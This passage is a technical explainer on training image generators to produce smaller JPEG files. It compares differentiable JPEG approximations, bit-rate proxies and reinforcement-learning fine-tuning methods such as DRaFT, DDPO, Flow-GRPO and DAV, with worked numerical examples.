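All of these approximations are inaccurate in some way. The straight-through estimator has the right values and the right overall trend, but its slope is the same at 2.0 as at 2.49, even though a small increase changes the rounded number only at 2.49. The cubic has larger slopes near the jumps, where small changes can affect the rounded number, but it still jumps by 0.75 at every halfway point, so its slopes account for only a quarter of the total rise. It also turns 0.34 into 0.039 instead of zero, which matters for file size because JPEG saves most of its space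 on exact zeros.

The Fourier series approximates the rounded values accurately, but its slope is erratic. At 2.34 the slope is negative, so an optimiser minimising the output would increase the coefficient. At 2.5 the slope is 21. Adding noise gives the right trend on average, but it turns a coefficient of 0.1 into anything from −0.4 to 0.6, so the exact zeros produced by rounding are lost.

Changing the forward pass also means that the simulated image is no longer exactly what JPEG would produce. *Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2018) tried two continuous replacements for rounding in a JPEG model. The model's results were equivalent to the standard codec's with ordinary rounding, but only a good approximation with the continuous functions.

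Fardin and colleagues, who measured a gradient of exactly zero through standard JPEG, repeated the measurement with the straight-through estimator. Every pixel had a non-zero gradient, and the gradient's overall length ranged from 10⁴ to 10⁹. This confirms that the gradient reaches the pixels, but any non-zero slope would pass the same test, including the Fourier series with its wrong signs. The gradients were noisy at quality 50, so they started at quality 95 and gradually lowered the minimum quality over the first half of the optimisation.

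### Which substitute works best

A better test of an approximation is whether following its gradient has the intended effect with the real codec. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) compared approximations this way, and Reich's thesis reports the comparison in more detail. He measured how closely each approximation reproduced real JPEG's output, then used its gradients to fool an image classifier.

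For the attack, he slightly changed the pixels of 5,000 photographs in ten steps, each following the sign of the gradient. He then compressed them with real JPEG and counted how many the classifier still recognised. Lower accuracy means more useful gradients. Closeness to real JPEG is measured in decibels, where an extra 3 dB means about half the squared error. Both columns are averages over quality settings from 1 to 99.

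| Rounding function | Closeness to real JPEG | Classifier accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier series | 41.3 dB | 39.5% |
| Constant slope of 0.1 | 42.4 dB | 25.7% |
| Tanh curve | 38.5 dB | 22.5% |
| Sigmoid curve | 42.3 dB | 20.3% |
| Cubic | 42.6 dB | 14.4% |

Without an attack, the classifier recognised 66.8% of the compressed photographs. The cubic approximation was the closest to real JPEG and produced the strongest attack. The Fourier series was nearly as close but produced by far the weakest attack, which Reich attributes to its oscillation.

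The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the constant slope of 0.1 in the table leads to nearly the same steps as the straight-through estimator's slope of 1. The cubic's advantage therefore probably comes from giving more weight to coefficients close to a jump. Reich also combined real rounding in the forward pass with the cubic's slope in the backward pass. This hybrid was the closest to real JPEG, at 43.5 dB, and its attack was almost as strong as the cubic's, with 15.0% accuracy. The plain estimator with a slope of 1 did clearly worse.

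These attacks depend on the decompressed picture, not the number of bits, so the ranking may not carry over to file size. The comparison does show that an accurate imitation needs more than a smooth rounding function. Earlier versions left out other whole-number operations, such as those that compute the step sizes. At quality 95, real JPEG turns a standard step size of 16 into 2, but the formula in Shin and Song's version gives 1.6. The example coefficient of 37.4 then becomes 23 instead of 19. At quality 1, their formula gives 800, while the real encoder caps the step size at 255.

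By adding these details and limiting the output to valid pixel values, Reich and colleagues came 3.47 dB closer to real JPEG on average than the best earlier approximation, and 9.51 dB closer at strong compression. These gains correspond to reductions in squared error by factors of roughly 2 and 9. Correct step sizes matter even more for estimating file size than for reproducing the picture, because an encoder that uses a step size of 1.6 instead of 2 counts the bits of a different file.

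### Estimating the number of bits

Reducing the file size requires a bit count, but for many other purposes it is enough to approximate the decoded image differentiably. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* leaves out Huffman coding because that stage is lossless and doesn't affect the image. *Divide-and-Conquer Posterior Sampling for Denoising Diffusion Priors* (2024) uses a differentiable JPEG to restore compressed photographs with a diffusion model, which doesn't require a bit count either.

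A simple rate proxy adds up a logarithm for every quantised coefficient:

$$\hat R = \sum_i \log_2\big(1 + |c_i|\big).$$

At c = 2.34 the formula gives 1.74 bits, with a slope of 0.43 bits per unit. The logarithm suits JPEG because the number of magnitude bits grows by one each time the coefficient roughly doubles. For coefficients of 1, 3 and 7, the formula gives 1, 2 and 3 bits, the same number of magnitude bits that JPEG writes. It leaves out the Huffman codes that precede those bits, so its estimate is always too low.

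The two blocks from the earlier comparison of quality settings, one with faint grain (20 coefficients of 4) and the other with a strong edge (5 coefficients of 100), show how well this works.

| Block | Step size | Real bits | Proxy with rounding | Proxy without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grain | 2 | 84 | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Strong edge | 2 | 69 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Faint grain | 16 | 4 | 0 | 6.4 |
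| Strong edge | 16 | 34 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

If the coefficients are rounded first, multiplying the proxy by 2.5 brings it close to the real count in all four rows. Without rounding, the proxy assigns 6.4 bits to grain that the encoder discards at the larger step size. An optimiser could then lower the estimate considerably by removing faint texture from the whole picture, without making the file any smaller.

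The straight-through estimator avoids this problem. For the coefficient of 37.4, it evaluates the logarithm at the rounded value of 2, where the slope is 0.48. Dividing by the step size of 16 and multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.075 bits per unit, which equals the average trend calculated above between 20 and 60. A coefficient that already rounds to zero usually gets no gradient, because PyTorch sets the slope of |c| at zero to zero. That is fine for making files smaller, but it is a problem for making them larger, since these coefficients would never start to grow.

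The formula fails when the number of bits a coefficient takes depends on its neighbours. With typical codes, changing the sequence 1, 1, 4 to 1, 0, 4 raises the size from 12 bits to 13, but lowers the proxy from 4.3 to 3.3. Position causes even larger errors. If a brightness block's only non-zero AC coefficient is a 1, the AC codes take 7 bits when it comes first in zigzag order and 50 when it comes last, because the encoder must also encode the 62 zeros before it. The proxy gives 1 bit in both cases. Said, Singh and Pourreza rejected sums of separate estimates for video codecs because of this weakness.

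### Learning the bit count from data

A researcher can estimate how common each value is instead of using a fixed formula. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol with probability p, so a value that occurs 80% of the time takes about 0.3 bits and one that occurs 3% of the time takes about 5 bits. The average number of bits per symbol is the entropy, which JPEG's run-length and Huffman codes are designed to approach.

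Talebi, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Better Compression with Deep Pre-Editing*, used this approach to train a network that edits photographs before compression. They needed a probability that changes smoothly with the coefficients, and additive noise supplies one. Let x be a coefficient divided by its step size, with probability density p, and let u be a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. The density of x + u at a whole number n is

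$$p_{x+u}(n) = \int_{n-1/2}^{n+1/2} p(x)\,dx = P\big(\mathrm{round}(x) = n\big).$$

The smooth density of the noisy coefficient equals, at every whole number, the probability that the original coefficient rounds to that number. The density interpolates between these values, and its logarithm has a gradient.

A very small neural network learns this density from the data. Talebi and colleagues trained four of these networks, one each for the DC and AC coefficients of the brightness channel and of the colour channels. For the DC coefficients, they used the differences between neighbouring blocks, as JPEG does. The rate proxy is the sum of the four estimates.

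Across 24 photographs, each compressed at quality settings of 10, 15 and 20, the correlation between estimated and real JPEG bit rates was 0.98. The estimates were right only up to a constant factor, which does no harm in training because the bit count has an adjustable weight.

The fit is good, but only over a narrow range. All the files were below 1 bit per pixel, or less than 33 kB for a 512 × 512 image. At that image size, a 60 kB file has 1.8 bits per pixel, and papers that use quality 95 often work with larger files. Luo and colleagues used the same kind of estimator to tune quantisation tables, and according to Reich it tends to overestimate the real size, especially at higher bit rates. A correlation across different photographs also doesn't establish that the estimate responds correctly when one photograph changes a little, which is what a gradient describes.

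Talebi and colleagues provide some evidence on this point, because they measured their results with standard JPEG. In one example at quality 20, the smoothing part of their network reduced the real bit rate by about 10%, from 1.15 to 1.03 bits per pixel. In another, the part that slightly warps the picture reduced it by about 2%, from 0.725 to 0.708. The proxy's gradient therefore led to smaller real files, while another part of the training objective kept the compressed picture close to the original.

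Reich trained a larger network to predict the file size directly, without relying on the theory. Its input is the quantised coefficients of all the blocks together, so it can in principle learn how zeros and neighbours affect the codes. He trained it on the sizes of real JPEG files with many different quantisation tables. Its average error stayed below 5% on street scenes and reached about 6% at worst on a more varied collection of photographs. On ImageNet, which is more varied still, the error grew considerably for large files.

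A proxy can predict file size accurately and still have a poor gradient. If it differed from the true size by 0.01 sin(1000x), its value would never be off by more than 0.01, but its slope could be off by 10. Reich acknowledges that he could not test the gradients directly, but he updated the size network on real files at every twelfth training step so that it kept up with the tables his system was choosing. Anyone training an image generator would need a similar precaution, since the generator's pictures gradually become less like the photographs the proxy was trained on.

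### Passing the gradient through the sampler

A differentiable codec with a rate proxy gives the gradient of the estimated file size with respect to the image. Updating the generator's weights also requires backpropagating that gradient through the denoising steps, which Clark and colleagues do in Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT).

Each denoising step uses the same weights, so the derivative of the final image is a sum with one term per step:

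$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\, \frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t, t)}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is one denoising step, which turns $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, and $J_s$ describes how the output of step s changes with its input. The last step, t = 1, contributes directly, while the contribution of the first step, t = 50, is multiplied by 49 of these factors. If each factor lengthened the gradient by 20%, it would end up about 7,600 times longer, and the earliest steps would dominate the total.

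DRaFT-K keeps only the gradient terms for the last K sampling steps. The sampler still runs all 50 steps, but the program treats the image that enters the last K steps as a constant. Clark and colleagues compared several values of K by training models to maximise a reward, which was the score from a network that predicts which images people prefer. The base model scored 0.270 on this reward.

| Steps included in the gradient | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
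|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score after training | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.347 |

Using the complete gradient gave the worst result. Clipping the gradient's norm before each update helped considerably with K = 50 and made almost no difference with K = 1, as expected if long chains make the gradient explode, but it didn't close the gap. For K above 30, the gradient was also nearly perpendicular to the one for K = 1, and clipping the norm doesn't correct the direction.

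With K = 1, training doesn't account for how the weights affect the picture in the first 49 steps. It still changes those steps, because all the steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues tried generating pictures with the original weights first and then switching to the trained weights. The pictures didn't change much unless the trained weights were used for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

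The single-step version can be improved by adding a little noise to the finished image, repeating the last denoising step and averaging the gradients. Doing this twice per image added about 10% to the computation and made training roughly twice as efficient. The preference score rose to 0.354.

### The JPEG reward in DRaFT is not file size

Clark and colleagues also trained a model for what they call JPEG compressibility. They rewrote JPEG in JAX, a framework similar to PyTorch, but they did not estimate the number of bits. Their reward is

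$$r(x) = -\lVert x - d(c(x)) \rVert^2,$$

where c compresses the image and d decompresses it. This measures how much damage the compression does. They used a fixed compression ratio of 4×. If that held for every image, an uncompressed 512 × 512 picture of 786 kB always became a file of 197 kB, and the reward could not have depended on file size at all.

Unlike file size, this reward has a useful gradient even with ordinary rounding. A tiny change in the image leaves the decompressed picture unchanged, so the gradient is −2(x − d(c(x))), and following it moves each coefficient towards the nearest multiple of its step size. The reward also has no jumps, because halfway between two multiples the error is the same whichever way the encoder rounds. The straight-through estimator would do harm here, because it treats the decompressed coefficient as changing by the same amount as the original, which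 makes the rounding error appear constant and its gradient zero.

The grain and edge blocks show that the two objectives can conflict. The DCT preserves squared error, so we can calculate the distortion directly from the coefficients.

| Block | Bits, step size 16 | Squared error, step size 16 | Bits, step size 2 | Squared error, step size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint grain | 4 | 320 | 84 | 0 |
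| Strong edge | 34 | 80 | 69 | 0 |

With a step size of 16, the grain disappears, which makes its block very small but causes a large error. The edge survives almost unchanged, so its block gets a higher DRaFT reward even though it takes many more bits. With a step size of 2, all the coefficients are exact multiples of the step size, so both blocks get the best possible DRaFT reward despite taking many bits.

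The gradients can also differ in direction. A coefficient of 12 with a step size of 16 rounds to 1, which decodes as 16. Raising the coefficient to 16 reduces the error, but saving bits requires lowering it below 8.

A whole picture can have the same problem. Talebi and colleagues point out that compressing an image again with the same settings does not change it. A detailed photograph that has already been JPEG-compressed would therefore get a nearly perfect DRaFT reward, even if its file is large.

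In practice the two objectives often agree. At moderate quality, most coefficients in a photograph are smaller than half a step, so they round to zero and the error equals the coefficient itself. Reducing the error then means removing fine detail, which also tends to make files smaller. The pictures that Clark and colleagues show have plain backgrounds of a single colour and foregrounds with little fine detail. These would probably compress to small files, but the description of the experiment gives no file sizes, so it can't serve as a measurement of how well DRaFT reduces them. (The reverse objective led to high-frequency texture and, after too much training, a loss of meaningful content.)

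The evidence that a rate proxy would work inside DRaFT is indirect. Talebi and colleagues used a proxy to train an image editor, and Luo and colleagues used one to tune quantisation tables. Clark and colleagues sent gradients through a generator, but with a different reward. Combining the two methods is mathematically possible. The main uncertainty is whether the proxy stays accurate as the generator changes its images to reduce the predicted file size.

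### When this approach is suitable

Researchers can easily rewrite JPEG as a differentiable approximation because they know how it works. They can't do this with a company's private encoder, so they would have to train a network to imitate it from examples, an approach Reich used for file size.

Some other discrete metrics also have smooth substitutes. Clark and colleagues wanted more strawberries in pictures of fruit bowls and fewer people in pictures of markets. They used the sum of an object detector's confidence scores instead of the object count, and this worked for both increasing and decreasing the number of objects.

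The results also need checking with the real encoder, at the quality setting that matters to the user. In *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), a differentiable JPEG model at quality 50 preserved the picture about as well as the standard codec does at quality 80. Reporting file sizes from one and image quality from the other would combine measurements of two different files.

Rescoring takes one reward query per image and needs no gradient, so a researcher can do it throughout training instead of only at the end. If the estimated size keeps falling while the real size levels off, the generator has started to exploit the proxy's errors, and further training on the proxy is pointless. With a slow simulator, though, these checks could use up much of the time the approximation was supposed to save.

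## Fine-tuning the generator with rewards from sampled images

A generator can learn to make images with smaller files without any approximation of JPEG. The training program generates many images, saves them with an ordinary JPEG encoder and adjusts the weights to make images with small files more likely. This works because the generator is random, so the average file size over many images changes smoothly with the weights, even though the file size of one image is a step function of its pixels.

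### Why an average over random samples has a slope

Suppose a codec spends one extra bit when a coefficient x, already divided by its step size, is greater than 2.5. At x = 2.3 the extra cost is zero, and so is its slope. Now suppose the generator draws x from a normal distribution with a mean μ of 2.3 and a standard deviation σ of 0.5. About 34.5% of the draws exceed 2.5, so the expected cost is 0.345 bits. In general,

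$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = 1 - \Phi\Big(\frac{2.5-\mu}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\Big(\frac{2.5-\mu}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The slope at μ = 2.3 is 0.74 bits per unit. Raising the mean to 2.31 pushes a few more draws over the threshold and raises the expected cost to about 0.352.

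The slopes over all possible means add up to 1, the full height of the step, so the average passes the test that rounding failed. How useful the slope is depends on the amount of randomness.

| Standard deviation | Expected cost at a mean of 2.3 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.159 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.08 |

With very little randomness, almost no draw crosses the threshold, so the objective is still nearly flat between steps. Too much randomness puts most draws far from the threshold on one side or the other, and a small shift in the mean then barely changes how many cross it.

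### Estimating the slope from rewards alone

Nobody has such a formula for a real generator, but the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, recovers the slope from samples. Its derivation writes the average reward as an integral and uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x)\, r(x)\,dx = \int r(x)\, p_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\,\big].$$

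The probability must be differentiable, but the reward need not be, because it is only used as a multiplier. Language models also meet this condition, because the probability of the chosen word changes smoothly with the model's weights even though the word itself does not.

In the example, the gradient of log p with respect to the mean is (x − μ)/σ². A draw of 2.7 takes one bit and contributes 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 to the estimate, while a draw of 2.1 takes no bits and contributes zero. Over many draws, the contributions average 0.74, the same slope as before.

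The estimator's weakness is its variance, meaning how much the estimate differs from one sample to the next. The table gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true slope.

| Number that multiplies the gradient | Standard deviation of one estimate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The extra bit | 1.19 | 260 |
| The extra bit plus a constant 60 bits | 121 | 2.7 million |
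| The cost minus its average | 0.74 | 100 |

Adding a constant to every loss leaves the true slope unchanged, but each sample then pushes the mean up or down with a strength of about 60, and only the tiny imbalance between these pushes indicates the slope. Subtracting the average loss, known as a baseline, removes most of the noise, and all practical methods do something similar.

A file's size also sums the contributions of thousands of coefficients. With 10,000 independent coefficients like this one, each with its own mean, estimating the slope for one mean would take about 1.7 million samples even with a baseline, because the other 9,999 add so much random variation. If one weight moves all 10,000 means together, about 270 samples are enough, since the slope then grows as fast as the noise. A generator's weights affect the whole picture, and many pictures at once, which probably helps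 explain why tens of thousands of samples can train a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

### DDPO: scoring each denoising step

The estimator needs log p for each finished image, and a diffusion model cannot compute that. Black and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps instead.

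DDPO treats image generation as a series of decisions. The situation at each step consists of the prompt, the step number and the noisy image $x_t$. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The sampler draws this action from a normal distribution, so its log-probability is exact and simple:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

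The reward is zero at every step but the last, where it is the reward of the finished image. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of the whole path from noise to image, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The plain DDPO estimator is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big].$$

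In effect, the program stores the random noise that the sampler added at each step. Training then moves the network's mean towards the point reached by adding that noise if the image turned out better than average, and away from it if the image turned out worse. Each term of the sum involves one network evaluation, with $x_t$ held fixed, so gradients don't have to pass through the encoder, the decoder or a chain of 50 steps, where they could explode.

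The drawback is crude credit assignment. All 50 steps used to generate a good image get the same credit, even if only a few of them made the file small. The other steps add noise to the training signal, which averages out only over many images.

The plain estimator also wastes data. It requires samples from the current weights, so after a single update the whole batch is out of date. DDPO's other version corrects for this by multiplying each term by the ratio

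$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)},$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the weights that generated the image. This technique is importance sampling. If the mean was 0.50, the standard deviation 0.1 and the sampled value 0.58, then moving the mean to 0.51 makes that sample 7.8% more likely, and the ratio is 1.078.

The ratio becomes unreliable for a whole image, because small changes accumulate. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 × 512 picture with 16,384 numbers. Shifting the mean of each by just a hundredth of a standard deviation typically makes the ratio for one step land anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.6. Black and colleagues therefore clip it, with the objective of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

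$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\, A\big).$$

Here A is the normalised reward and κ is the clip range. Once a sample with positive A has become more likely by a factor of 1 + κ, the objective goes flat and the sample stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens to a sample with negative A once its likelihood has fallen to 1 − κ times its original value. DDPO needed a κ of only 0.0001, far smaller than in ordinary reinforcement learning tasks.

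The normalised reward is the image's reward minus the running average for its prompt, divided by the running standard deviation for that prompt. Comparing images within a prompt matters when the reward depends on file size, because some subjects are harder to compress than others. For example, four pictures of hedgehogs might take 90, 100, 100 and 110 kB, while four of polar bears take 40, 45, 45 and 50 kB.

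| Picture | Compared with all eight | Compared with its own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog, 90 kB | Worse than average | +1.41 |
| Polar bear, 50 kB | Better than average | −1.41 |

With a single average reward for all prompts, training would encourage every image of a polar bear and discourage every image of a hedgehog, even though the prompt determines the animal.

Classifier-free guidance also complicated training. Updating only the prediction that uses the prompt made performance deteriorate quickly after the first round. Black and colleagues think this happened because the guidance strength no longer suited the changed model. They fixed it by training the combined, guided prediction that the sampler uses.

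### The JPEG experiment

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 398 animal prompts with 50 denoising steps per image. They updated the denoising network and left the text encoder and the image decoder unchanged. In each round, the program generated 256 images and measured their file sizes. The plain version made one update with all 256. The importance-sampling version split them into four batches of 64 and made four updates, so the ratio affected only the later batches.

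A run of about 50,000 images took roughly four hours on a TPU v4-64, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The run included about 195 rounds and 2.5 million denoising steps, but only about 126 images per prompt. Each round has 256 images for 398 prompts, so a typical prompt does not appear in every round, which is why the program has to keep running averages.

The average file size fell steadily as the model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left. In the reverse task, which rewarded large files, long training reduced the images to pure noise. The importance-sampling version did slightly better than the plain one, probably because it made four times as many updates from the same images. The results are plotted curves from one base model, with no table of final sizes in kilobytes, so they support a ranking of the methods better than a precise estimate of the reduction.

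It is less certain whether a model trained to make small files will also do so for new prompts. Black and colleagues measured generalisation only for the aesthetic reward. After they trained the model on 45 animals, its scores rose strongly for 38 unseen animals and somewhat less for 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and chairs. Smoothing a background is probably no harder to transfer than an artistic style, though this is a guess.

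### Reward-weighted regression

The method that DDPO beat, reward-weighted regression (RWR), is easier to implement because it reuses the ordinary training procedure of a diffusion model. The program generates images, gives each one a weight that depends on its reward, and trains the model on them as if they were new photographs. The usual weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta r(x)},$$

where Z makes the weights add up to one. A simpler version keeps the best images with equal weight and discards the others. Black and colleagues kept the best 10% for each prompt, and this worked about as well.

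When RWR weights the base model's images by $e^{\beta r}$, the result is exactly the ideal distribution $p^\star$ from the KL-penalised objective, with α = 1/β. Each further round multiplies by the same factor again. In the invented example of the three dog pictures, one perfect round with β = 1/20 per kilobyte would lower the average size from 95.6 to 66.7 kB. A second would lower it to 27.5 kB, which corresponds to α = 10 kB. Repeating the procedure therefore weakens the link to the base model even though β stays the same.

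Black and colleagues describe RWR as optimising the reward "very approximately", because the denoising loss is only a bound on the log-probability of an image. RWR also cannot use negative weights, so it can only reduce a bad image's influence, whereas DDPO trains the model to avoid such an image.

On both JPEG tasks and the aesthetic task, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than RWR for the same number of reward queries. Fresher data could have accounted for part of the gap, because RWR generated 10,000 images per round and therefore completed only five rounds in 50,000 queries. Black and colleagues checked this by varying the number of rounds. More frequent sampling improved RWR up to a point and then made it worse, and its rewards never matched DDPO's.

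### What it costs to do without a gradient

Sampling is a slow way to learn from a differentiable reward. Clark and colleagues found that their gradient method, DRaFT, was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the aesthetic score. They used corrected DDPO results from Black and colleagues because, they report, the original ones came from a buggy implementation. In the corrected results, DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. A 200-fold speedup would reduce that to 250 if it applied directly to reward queries. It is unclear whether the bug also affected the JPEG curves.

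Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) later found a smaller gap in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, where they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with both methods. DDPO took 72.2 GPU hours to reach 6.84, while their version of DRaFT reached 7.22 in 1.7 hours, about 42 times faster. With a KL penalty, DDPO was faster, taking 82.7 hours to reach 6.93 while DRaFT took 220 hours to reach 6.78. The speed of a gradient method therefore depends a lot on how far the user lets the model move from the base model.

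Neither comparison transfers to file size. DRaFT's JPEG reward measures compression damage, so there is no published comparison of how quickly DDPO and a gradient method reach the same file size. A differentiable proxy for file size would also introduce errors, whereas DDPO optimises the real file size. Measuring a JPEG's size takes almost no time compared with generating the picture, so the time saved by using a gradient would come from generating fewer pictures.

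### Adding randomness to flow models

Newer image generators mostly use flow matching, and their samplers normally draw noise only at the start. The average file size over starting noises is still smooth, but DDPO can't be used with these samplers because each step has only one possible outcome and therefore no useful log-probability.

In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues solved this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one that produces the same distribution of images. A flow-matching model trains on mixtures of an image $x_0$ and noise ε,

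$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and its network v predicts the difference ε − x₀. Sampling runs from t = 1, which is pure noise, to t = 0. The ordinary sampler takes steps of size h by subtracting h times the network's prediction. The random version is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\xi, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta,$$

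where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Substituting the definitions shows that $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise still in the picture. Each step therefore removes a little extra old noise and puts new noise in its place.

A numerical example shows how the two changes balance. At t = 0.5, half of the mixture is noise, and an ordinary step of 0.025 reduces the noise level to 0.475. With σ = 0.7 and a perfect noise estimate, the random step leaves 0.463 of the old noise and adds 0.111 of new noise. Independent noises combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 0.476, close to the ordinary step's 0.475. The match is exact only for infinitely small steps. With a step of 0.1, the random step gives a noise level of 0.415 instead of 0.4.

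*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces the construction to the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of randomly moving particles spreads. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, so the added noise is strong at the start and fades towards the end. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean, so DDPO's method applies again.

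The update uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training. It generates a group of images from the same prompt and normalises each reward by the group's mean and standard deviation. These group statistics replace DDPO's running averages, which lag behind as the model improves. The objective has the same clipped ratio as before and also contains a KL penalty on each step. *AdaGRPO* (2026), a later extension, uses almost the same objective.

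To save time, Liu and colleagues trained on images made in 10 sampling steps, then used the usual 40 with the finished model. The 10-step images were worse but still informative enough for their rewards. A file-size reward could be more sensitive to this shortcut. JPEG uses many bits to encode faint grain at high quality settings, so a model could increase its reward partly by removing noise that a 40-step image would not have contained.

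The Flow-GRPO experiments did not include file size, but two of them used discrete metrics. On GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks counts, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95%. Its accuracy at writing requested text in a picture rose from 59% to 92%. Both rewards give partial credit, which avoids many of the ties that a pass-or-fail test would produce. A picture with three of four requested dogs scores 0.75, as does a sign that reads "OPEM" instead of "OPEN".

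Several related methods change where the randomness enters. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which improves recordings of speech, makes only a window of early steps random, an idea from earlier image methods. It trains only on those steps, which reduces the computation needed for training. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) avoids the conversion to a random sampler and treats the update as a comparison of distances between samples. Liu and colleagues also mention a text-to-speech method whose network predicts a variance as well as a mean, although this requires retraining the base model.

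Early noise is particularly useful for optimising file size because it changes the composition of the picture, such as whether there is a detailed background. Noise in the last steps mainly changes fine grain. An optimiser that explores only early steps would probably find compositions that compress well but would learn little about texture.

### Searching for good images and then training on them

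All these methods rely on the model producing small files by chance. Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization (DAV), by Lee and colleagues, searches for them instead. It alternates between a search phase, which finds better images than the model would usually make, and a training phase, which teaches the model to produce them without the search.

The search works at every denoising step. For the JPEG tasks, the program draws 16 candidates for the next noisy image from the model's own distribution. From each candidate the network predicts the finished picture in one go, and the program measures the size of that prediction's file. It then picks one candidate at random with probability proportional to

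$$\exp\Big(\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}}{\alpha}\; r(\hat x_0)\Big),$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the predicted picture and γ = 0.9. The factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ is about 0.006 at the first of 50 steps and reaches 1 at the last. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.005. If the reward is in kilobytes, a saving of 0.1 kB makes a candidate only 12% more likely at the first step, but almost certain to win at the last.

The discount makes sense for file size because an early prediction is close to an average of many possible pictures. Averaging blurs detail, so the predicted picture tends to compress to a smaller file than any finished picture the model could produce. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions are inaccurate at high noise levels.

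In the training phase, the model learns to make the selected steps more likely. This minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty used elsewhere. This direction strongly penalises missing any kind of image that the search found, which pushes the model to cover all of them, while the usual direction lets it concentrate on one. The variant for the JPEG tasks, DAV-KL, also penalises distance from the base model.

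Six rounds of DAV-KL on Stable Diffusion 1.5 clearly outperformed 100 rounds of DDPO at both shrinking and enlarging files, and took 14.3 GPU hours compared with DDPO's 28.7. In the sample images, DAV-KL kept the main parts of the animals, while DDPO left unnecessary background texture. The rewards again appear only as curves. On the aesthetic task, DDPO kept improving until about round 400, so stopping it at 100 rounds may have been too early.

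Comparing GPU hours also leaves out a large difference in queries. DDPO measures one file per image, while DAV as described measures 16 at each of 50 steps, or 800 per image. If both methods use the same number of images per round, six rounds of DAV use 48 times as many queries as 100 rounds of DDPO. This difference hardly matters for JPEG file size, but it would rule out using a slow simulator as the reward.

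The search seems to be essential. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a reweighting of ordinary samples, similar to RWR, the aesthetic score did not rise. DAV also works for generators with discrete output. In DNA sequence design, it reached a slightly higher predicted activity than DDPO, 7.71 against 7.51, with much more varied sequences.

### Generators that need only one step

A one-step generator $T_\theta(z)$ has no denoising chain, so it lacks the intermediate step probabilities that a method like DDPO uses. Hwang and colleagues instead train a helper network that supplies a direction for improvement.

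Their target is again the base distribution with each image weighted by $e^{\beta r}$. They approach it in small steps along a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far, in squared pixel differences, the images of one must move to turn it into the other. At each step, they look for a distribution that is closer to the target without moving the images far.

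In practice, a frozen copy of the generator, $T_{\text{old}}$, produces images. The program measures their files and gives each image a weight. In the experiments with 256 × 256 pictures, an image whose file is one standard deviation smaller than average gets a weight 2.7 times as large as an average one. The helper network v, which plays the role of the discriminator in adversarial training, learns to give high values to the heavily weighted images and low values to those of the current generator. The generator then minimises

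$$\frac{1}{2h}\,\big\lVert T_\theta(z) - T_{\text{old}}(z)\big\rVert^2 - v\big(T_\theta(z)\big).$$

The left term keeps each picture close to what the old generator made from the same noise, while the right term pulls it towards pictures with small files. The reward needs no gradient because it only sets the weights of images from the frozen copy. The gradient comes from v, a kind of learned substitute for the missing derivative that, unlike a rate proxy, does not predict the number of bits.

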